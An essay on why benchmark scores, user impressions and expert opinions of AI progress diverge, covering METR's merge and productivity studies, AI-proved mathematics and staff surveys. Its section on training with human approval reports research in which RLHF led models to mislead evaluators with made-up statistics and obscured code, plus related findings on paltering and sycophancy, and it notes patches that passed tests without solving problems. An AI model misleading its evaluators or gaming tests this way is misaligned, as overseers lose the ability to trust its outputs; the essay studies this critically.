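Benchmarks and real projects can have different standards for finished work. In an open-source project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how early-2025 AI agents did on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's researchers picked one attempt per task at random and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was.

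METR (2025) looked for five kinds of failure: missing or incorrect core functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other code quality problems. The benchmark's tests mainly detect the first. The study was small, covering a single model, and the judges were METR's own researchers, who knew that an AI had written the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes) for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 patches and failed the other 31. METR used the failed patches to check whether the tests were rejecting good code, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 problems.

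The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers are evidently not very consistent, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to make the comparison fairer.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts (56%), but by the unadjusted figure the maintainers would have merged only about 21% of all attempts.

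Some of the rejected patches had a bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not solve the original problem at all, although they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons differed from model to model:

| Model | Problems passed, out of 95 | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | More accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem |
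| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted patches than 3.7 Sonnet; many more that failed only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Substantially worse code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Opus 4 solved nine more problems than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged almost no more of its solutions. Sonnet 4.5 solved only three more than Opus 4, yet the maintainers saw a real improvement in the code. GPT-5 and Opus 4 had almost the same test scores, but a programmer who had to maintain the code for years would probably have preferred Opus 4.

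The models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so it does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. All five models are now at least a year old, and the results can't be applied to Astra, whose code quality even Browne thought much improved.

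The study does show that a score of 60% did not mean a model could finish 60% of a project's problems on its own. The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at release.

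### When a small gain feels large

People can also notice a big improvement when scores have barely moved. One reason is that long tasks multiply small errors. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability r, and that a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

P = rⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of four points, while someone who delegates 20-step tasks would see the success rate more than double.

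| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

Each row has a fifth as many errors as the row above, so the model goes five times as long, on average, before making a mistake. Real steps are not independent, and a good agent also corrects some of its own errors. If a model gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs four out of five of them in time, its effective reliability is 99%. A test that marks only first attempts would give this model the same score as one that gets 5% wrong and repairs nothing.

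The change feels even larger if it makes delegation worthwhile for the first time. Suppose that a task takes an engineer two hours, and that briefing a model and checking its work takes her one hour. If the model fails, she does the task herself. The time she can expect to spend, in minutes, is

60 + (1 − P) × 120.

With P = 0.36 this is 137 minutes, so using the model takes her longer than working alone. With P = 0.82 it is 82 minutes, which saves her more than half an hour. The two methods take the same time at P = 0.5, so a rise from 45% to 55% would give her a reason to start delegating, while a rise from 20% to 45% would not, even though it would look more impressive on a chart.

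The reactions to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 fit this account. Alderson, in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, writes that at first he noticed no difference at all from Sonnet 4.5. After giving it longer jobs, such as analysing a huge dataset and building dashboards from it, he found that he could go for an hour or more without having to stop and correct it. He felt that agents could now work about five times as long before things fell apart. Willison, too, recognised the size of the change only in retrospect. (The match between Alderson's fivefold estimate and the table is a coincidence, since he measured nothing.)

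Someone who trusts a model more will interrupt it less, so a drop in interruptions could partly reflect a change in the user. Alderson checked the results, expecting many mistakes, and says the work was right about 95% of the time. A log of corrections for both models on similar jobs would be better evidence. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, gives a similar reason for regarding Fable 5 as a jump seven months later. He noticed the change in the boring parts of his work, including how rarely he had to fix the output.

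Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out a few days before Opus 4.5, impressed Alderson with its web design. In conversation he could hardly tell it from other models, but its web pages looked good enough to use as prototypes, while other models had given him plain pages full of emojis. He knew of no benchmark that tested this kind of taste, so the tests he knew may have missed a substantial improvement. He admits that he is not a professional designer, and suggests asking a panel of designers to rank screenshots of different models' work.

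### When the benchmark is right and the user is wrong

Kan and colleagues defend Astra's high score by arguing that most of its online critics aren't working on problems hard enough to test a frontier model's limits. They think online verdicts mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with.

The first half of the argument is generally sound, as the table shows. If reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.8%, a user with five-step tasks goes from 95% success to 99%. At 20 tasks a week, her failures drop from one a week to one every five weeks, a change she could easily attribute to luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need nearly 300 tasks with each model. On 100-step tasks, where success rises from 37% to 82%, she would need only about 17 with each. A benchmark of long, difficult tasks can therefore reveal progress that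 she can't realistically notice. Alderson similarly concluded that he was terrible at judging models by chatting with them.

It is less convincing as a defence of Astra, because Browne's project was hard and he had hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of experience with the model. Kan and colleagues also agree with him that Astra is weak at software engineering. The benchmarks and the critics therefore agree more about programming than the overall rankings suggest.

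There is more reason to believe the scores in fields that the critics did not test. 爱范儿 reports that Astra beat its predecessor by nine percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. A programmer's bad week with Astra is hardly evidence against that result, although OpenAI published the figure and, as Mowshowitz notes, companies select charts that make their models look good. A chemist with difficult problems could reasonably try Astra despite the reviews. She might still find its reports unreadable, since the score does not measure how clearly the model writes.

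Users can also fail to notice that a model has become cheaper to run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results from fewer output tokens, and Keverenge reports that Astra set new records at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. A subscriber who never reaches her monthly limit pays the same as before and sees only the quality of the answers. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month would save $80,000 a month if the cost per task fell from $12 to $4, even if the answers were only as good as before.

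## Can experts judge a model that surpasses them?

A user whose tasks are easy for a frontier model can't tell when the next one is better. Goedecke argues that judges have a similar problem when a model becomes cleverer than they are. People can easily tell when someone is less clever than they are, because he misses the point or contradicts himself. When they talk to someone cleverer, they may notice only that they are confused, which also happens when someone talks nonsense.

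Goedecke compares judging AI models to judging chess engines. He is a weak player who would lose to the engines of the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of chess skill, he would have been impressed as engines went from laughably bad to beating him every time. After that, he would have thought progress had stopped, although modern engines have double the rating. He writes that if AI models kept getting smarter, people would see rapid progress until the models matched them, and then what looked like a plateau.

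The Elo formula shows how little a weak player can learn from her own games. Suppose she is rated 1200, an old engine 1800 and a new one 3600. Ignoring draws, her chance of winning a game is

1/(1 + 10^1.5) ≈ 3% against the old engine, and 1/(1 + 10^6) ≈ 0.0001% against the new one.

If a chess expert plays 20 games against the old engine and 20 against the new one, she will more likely than not lose all 40 and see no difference. But if she has the engines play each other, the old one will win only about one game in 32,000. She can then find out which engine is stronger from a short match, and she only needs to recognize checkmate.

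So the argument works only when judges must rely on their own ability and can't see who won. It also doesn't show that models are still improving, only that the feeling of a plateau is poor evidence either way, because people would notice the same plateau if progress had stopped.

### What a weaker judge can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Few people can work out in their heads which two prime numbers multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. Experts can similarly judge a model by running a program it wrote, going through its proof line by line, or setting it a problem whose difficulty they know well.

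Much professional work cannot be checked this way. A company may learn only years later whether its strategy was good, and it will never see how the alternative would have turned out. In safety tests, biologists usually have to grade a model's experimental plans without anyone having run the experiments. In these cases judges have to rely partly on how convincing the work is, and a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

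### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can lead a model to mislead people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, training doesn't discourage it.

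The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the code and write their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

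| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, public votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier human verdicts on the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

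RLHF raised approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the model had learned to invent more persuasive evidence, such as made-up statistics, and to stick to one line of argument. Before training, it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. Rewarding true correctness instead improved the model and made it mislead people far less often.

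The programming result is a little less surprising than it looks. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train on. Students in a pilot had mostly written simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, and the model got better at passing simple tests. The evidence from the questions is stronger, but those evaluators lacked time as well as skill. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read.

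The models were also tiny by current standards, with seven billion parameters each, so the error rates can't be applied to a frontier model or to a specialist who has a week to judge an answer. The mechanism still matters wherever developers train models on approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also led to more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links the same kind of training to models telling users what they want to hear. As a remedy, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating how an answer would turn out before anyone rates it.

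### From a graduate student to "ready for primetime"

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the best fields for seeing how experts' opinions change, because answers can be checked and several leading researchers recorded their views at the time.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, tested OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 on a hard complex analysis problem he had earlier given GPT-4, and judged the answer himself. Willison (2024) quotes his verdict that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with a lot of hints, but didn't come up with the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one.

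Tao's remark comparing o1 to a graduate student went viral as a general rating of the model. In an interview reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he said people had misinterpreted it and that he had not meant o1 was equivalent to a graduate student in every way.

*Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's own site, reports that by March 2026 Tao considered current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. He had moved from cautious experiments to regular use, including for the code and images in a paper on prime numbers. OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling this story. The article is also mostly about how useful models are as assistants, whereas in 2024 Tao judged how well a model could solve a hard problem.

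Other experts' assessments also went out of date quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the models of the time to be at about the level of contest problems. By May, an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

### Knuth's problem

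Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had been working for several weeks on a problem for a future volume. In an m × m × m grid, three one-way arrows leave each point, one for each coordinate. Each arrow leads to the point where that coordinate is one higher, or back to 0 if it was already at its highest value. The task is to divide the arrows into three sets, each forming a single closed tour of all m³ points. Knuth had solved it for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16, but they wanted a general rule.

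Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. Knuth (2026) reports in *Claude's Cycles* that the model tried one approach after another for about an hour and, on its 31st exploration, produced a program that worked for odd sizes. Stappers tested it on every odd m from 3 to 101. At the largest size, each tour has over a million steps, but a computer can easily check that it visits every point once.

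Those 50 tests made the rule very believable but did not prove that it always works. Knuth wrote the proof himself, and Kim Morrison then put it into a form that a computer could check. Knuth also showed that Claude's solution was one of exactly 760 of the same general kind. Claude had found a solution that Knuth had not, but Knuth could still fully judge it.

Knuth begins his note with "Shock! Shock!" and admits that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". He also reports that Stappers had to restart the model after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress. When Stappers asked it to go on to even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs properly. Within days, though, another of Knuth's friends got a rule for even values from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of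 it that seemed flawless to Knuth.

### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has recorded his changing views on his blog. In September 2025 he had just used GPT-5 to get past an obstacle in a proof. Its first answer was wrong, and he told it how he knew that. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that the model could help experts get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good.

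A year later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems, no fast algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than the standard methods do. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

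In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) described her first impressions of a proof. She thought the paper presenting it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she had to ask the model Astra to assemble basic claims scattered through the text. She could tell that the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre construction, which she called "alien craziness", but she could not confirm in an evening that the proof was correct.

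Aaronson was nevertheless "pretty sure" of the result, because it came with a certificate in Lean. A Lean proof is written so precisely that a small program can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. This matters a great deal for some recent results. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models in November, has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

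Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson wrote, "I'm no longer an expert on my own conjecture!" He said he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it, including four who wrote an exposition.

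Aaronson was still an expert on what the result meant. When the AI researcher Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that it had killed the dream of quantum supremacy (quantum computers doing things that ordinary ones can't), Aaronson could immediately explain why that was wrong. The proof rules out one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. A computer can use Lean to check a proof that no person has understood, but the resulting certificate doesn't include an explanation of why the theorem matters.

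By 25 November, Aaronson had gone further, writing in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, though people may need years to understand it. This is a sensible way to deal with more proofs than anyone can read, but it means his confidence in a new proof is no longer separate evidence that it is correct, because that confidence rests on the same certificates and the same companies' records. His opinion of how hard the problem was remains informative. For example, one of that week's proofs set a lower limit on the time any method needs to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. He had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

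### The cheapest network

Many of the same questions come up with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, a paper that the computer scientists Khanna, Putterman and Song posted on 23 November 2026. It solved a problem that had been open for decades: how to find a minimum spanning tree in linear time without making random choices. Given a set of points and a weight for each possible link between them, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the points with the lowest total weight. Linear time means that a network twice as large takes about twice as long.

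The best earlier method of this kind was already extremely close. Its running time had an extra factor that grows without limit, but so slowly that it would not exceed about 4 for any network that could exist. Removing that factor would therefore make no noticeable difference to a company planning cable routes, but it would astonish a theorist who had spent years trying to do it. Moshkovitz had worked on the problem for roughly two years.

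Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers say the model was 6.2 Astra and that their own work was to verify its output carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Only they saw how the work was done, but their statement is more believable than the same one from OpenAI would be, because researchers normally have every reason to claim credit for such ideas.

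GPT-6.2 Astra had been public for only six days, and several early testers had called it terrible. They were mostly judging its work on long programming projects, the clarity of its reports and the pleasantness of its tone, none of which required a new idea in graph theory.

### Why an expert's own problem is so persuasive

In August 2026, OpenAI's models solved a problem in quantum computing that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that the new results affected him personally in a way that earlier announcements had not. He hadn't heard of one of the earlier problems until an AI solved it, but he deeply felt the importance of the new ones.

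He had good reasons to take this more seriously than a benchmark score. He knew which approaches people had tried and why they had failed. An open problem also has no answer key that could have leaked into the training data, and an expert can recognise which parts of a solution are new. The mathematician Roman Sauer spotted one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he thought could hardly be further apart. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls those solutions deeply creative and says he is stunned.

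There are worse reasons too. People remember a result that touches their own life's work, and they may give it more weight than a hundred results elsewhere that are just as difficult. One success also says little about how often a model succeeds, especially if nobody reports the failures. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of solving any given expert's open problem, and that 300 experts each try one. The chance that at least one of them gets a solution is

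1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If 300 experts each tried one problem on an older model with a 0.1% chance of solving it, the chance of at least one success would be 26%. With 3,000 experts, it would rise to 95%. A single success therefore reveals less about a model's success rate when more people have tried the model, and experts who saw it fail are unlikely to write a blog post about the failure.

A single proof can still be excellent evidence of what a model can do, because it can't guess a long proof that people have sought for decades the way it might guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

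Readers can't estimate a model's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and organised the October results into 372 groups, a rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of everything the model tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer add that the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are included.

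A challenge with a fixed list of questions makes failures visible from the start. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes one called First Proof, which in February 2026 gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. With only ten questions, a model that solved five could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81% on similar questions.

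None of this shows that a new model is better than the last one unless someone also tries the old model. Knuth, for instance, doesn't say in his note whether an earlier Claude could have solved his problem. Two OpenAI results on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, allow a fairer comparison. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N data points. In October, OpenAI's model reduced the log N factor to about (log N)^0.9999999999999. Seven weeks later, a new paper reduced it to roughly the square root of log N, and proved that no method built from the same kind of steps can do better. With a million data points, log N (to base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the second result is a far larger improvement on the same problem. The difference may have come from a better model, more computing power or a better approach.

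### Why the impression fades

The October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' collection that he had considered such a result complete science fiction. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician as saying that a human would have earned an instant Fields Medal. The proof of the full hypothesis came on 20 November, and five days later Aaronson wrote that it already felt like last week's news.

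Aaronson gave a better example in the same post. Yupan Liu had just proved, with help from AI, that quantum interactive proofs with only two messages are as powerful as those with three or more. Aaronson thought this would have been one of the top results of 2025 in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Now he had to remind himself "it had even happened". The theorem was as difficult as it would have been a year earlier, but he was comparing it with the other news of the week.

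Fatigue also affects how experts judge a model. In August he had titled a post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, and after the proof of his own conjecture he wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all these solutions. A mathematician who spends a year understanding one proof knows how surprising each step is, but someone who sees ten announcements over dinner learns little more than that ten more problems have been solved.

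A more contentious reason is the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is known for saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess, and many people concluded that chess had only needed fast calculation.

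Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, attacks this habit as a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, claim that nobody ever denied it, and promise to reconsider when it does the next one. He proposes imagining the recent news sent back twenty years and asking whether people then would have called it the beginning of a singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI. He is certain that he would have, and allows "no backsies". As with Mollick's impossibility list, nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the result.

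But the people of 2006 could have been wrong about what the news implied. Hofstadter would have failed the same test with chess, since news of Deep Blue sent back to 1979 should have convinced him that machines had general intelligence. People treat chess or theorem-proving as a sign of general intelligence because humans who are good at either tend to be good at other things too. If a machine has one skill without the others, it is reasonable to stop treating that skill as a sign of the rest. Raising the standard is also the only way to keep comparing models once they all pass the old test, as Goedecke's trick questions show.

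Revising the standard is fair if the critic can say what the old task was supposed to indicate and what the machine still can't do. This was easy after Deep Blue, because the machine couldn't hold a conversation or learn another game. A critic of the recent proofs could point to Moshkovitz's complaint that the Unique Games paper was almost unreadable, and ask for a model that can explain its own ideas. She should set that standard before the next release and still count the proof as an achievement. It would be unfair to decide that famous open problems were never very hard only after a model has solved them.

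## Do experts know how much a model helps them?

A mathematician can usually tell whether a model solved her problem, but it is harder for her to tell how much sooner she finished a paper because of it, since she wrote the paper only once. Productivity uplift is how much more a person gets done with a model than without it, so anyone who estimates their own uplift has to guess what they would have done without the model. A randomised trial can provide that comparison by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI.

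### A coin toss for every task

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average.

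Each programmer listed real tasks from the project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks. On 136 of them they could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and on the other 110 they could use no generative AI. When AI was allowed, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

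Because the programmers had defined their tasks before the coin toss, they couldn't make AI look useful by writing more code or splitting one job into three. METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how difficult the programmers had expected each task to be. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

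| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn money for an accurate forecast. Their forecasts were still less accurate than those of the programmers, who knew their own projects.

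The trial was small, and its confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the programmers thought they had made. The slowdown result is now out of date, since the models were far weaker than today's. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The misjudgement remains more relevant, because the programmers had just spent many hours with the tools and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

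### Why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that regular contributors have. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models and unfamiliar software. They call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each reason separately.

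These reasons explain why the work took longer, but they mostly don't explain why the programmers thought it had been quicker. The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They had also recorded the times METR used to calculate the slowdown.

One likely difficulty is that tasks vary so much. Suppose that a task's actual time typically differs from its expected time by 60%. A programmer who compares eight tasks done with AI and seven done without it will typically be off by about 30 percentage points through luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about

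n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 / 0.19)² ≈ 156

tasks of each kind. The programmers completed about 15 tasks each in total.

Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because random errors would have made some programmers too pessimistic, and the average of 16 estimates would have been closer to the truth. Something must have biased them in AI's favour. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 119 easy minutes may feel shorter than 100 hard ones. They may also have been anchored to their own forecasts, since their average estimate fell only from 24% to 20%. In the experiments with imaginary AI, people also kept believing they had been helped when they had not. These explanations are conjecture, because the trial did not vary effort or expectations.

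### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. METR (2026) reported results in February from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

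Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, and that the trial had underestimated the benefit. Many programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

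An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four. With AI, all ten take

6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.2 hours,

a saving of 38%. If she keeps the four best tasks for AI and submits only the other six, the trial will find a saving of 10%, however carefully the researchers run it.

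The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also put people off. Some programmers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

Turning down paid work is stronger evidence of a belief than an answer in a survey, but it doesn't prove the belief is right, since people may simply enjoy working with AI. One programmer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. In the first trial, the programmers tended to keep using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down.

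METR's plans for better trials included shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. Its later pilot with Fable 5 used a fixed task but had no group working without AI.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and tried to ask better questions by separating speed from value. One question was how long the previous month's work would have taken without AI if the result had to be equally valuable. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

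The median answer was 3x for speed, but the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected such a gap. A researcher can use AI to build, in an hour, an interactive dashboard that would have taken her days, but the dashboard may barely improve her project.

The answers about value may be too high as well. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its earlier trials made them more realistic, but the staff may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

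### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive because of it.

They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. That is roughly

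0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 16%

of all their work. Some of it was useful testing and documentation, and some was what Anthropic calls "nice-to-have" tools. How much the 50% is worth depends partly on how valuable this extra work was, which the survey didn't measure.

Anthropic says the 50% roughly fits the 67% rise in code changes merged per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. But engineers can merge more changes by making each one smaller, and Anthropic had no comparison group without Claude.

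The company responded to METR's first trial by saying that the conditions that had slowed those programmers down, such as large projects and unwritten knowledge, closely matched the tasks its own staff prefer not to delegate. Choosing tasks well may explain some of the difference. However, METR's programmers could also work without the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, and they still took longer on the tasks where it was allowed.

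In April 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a much larger figure. Technical staff reported an average gain of roughly fourfold, which the card described as "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". METR notes that the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people, an improvement on the surveys in the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 system cards, which had fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions.

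The Mythos system card also said that AI was still "well short" of doubling the overall pace of Anthropic's progress. This seems at first to conflict with staff being four times as productive.

### Three meanings of fourfold

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the number meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several kinds of uplift. AI might be as useful as making every employee faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, or as useful as hiring more people of the same ability. Or the number might only mean that the tasks people did last week would have taken them longer without AI.

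Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours working with AI and produces a set of experiments and a polished dashboard. Without AI, the experiments would have taken her 60 hours and the dashboard another 100. Measured by the time the same tasks would have taken, her uplift is 160/40 = 4.

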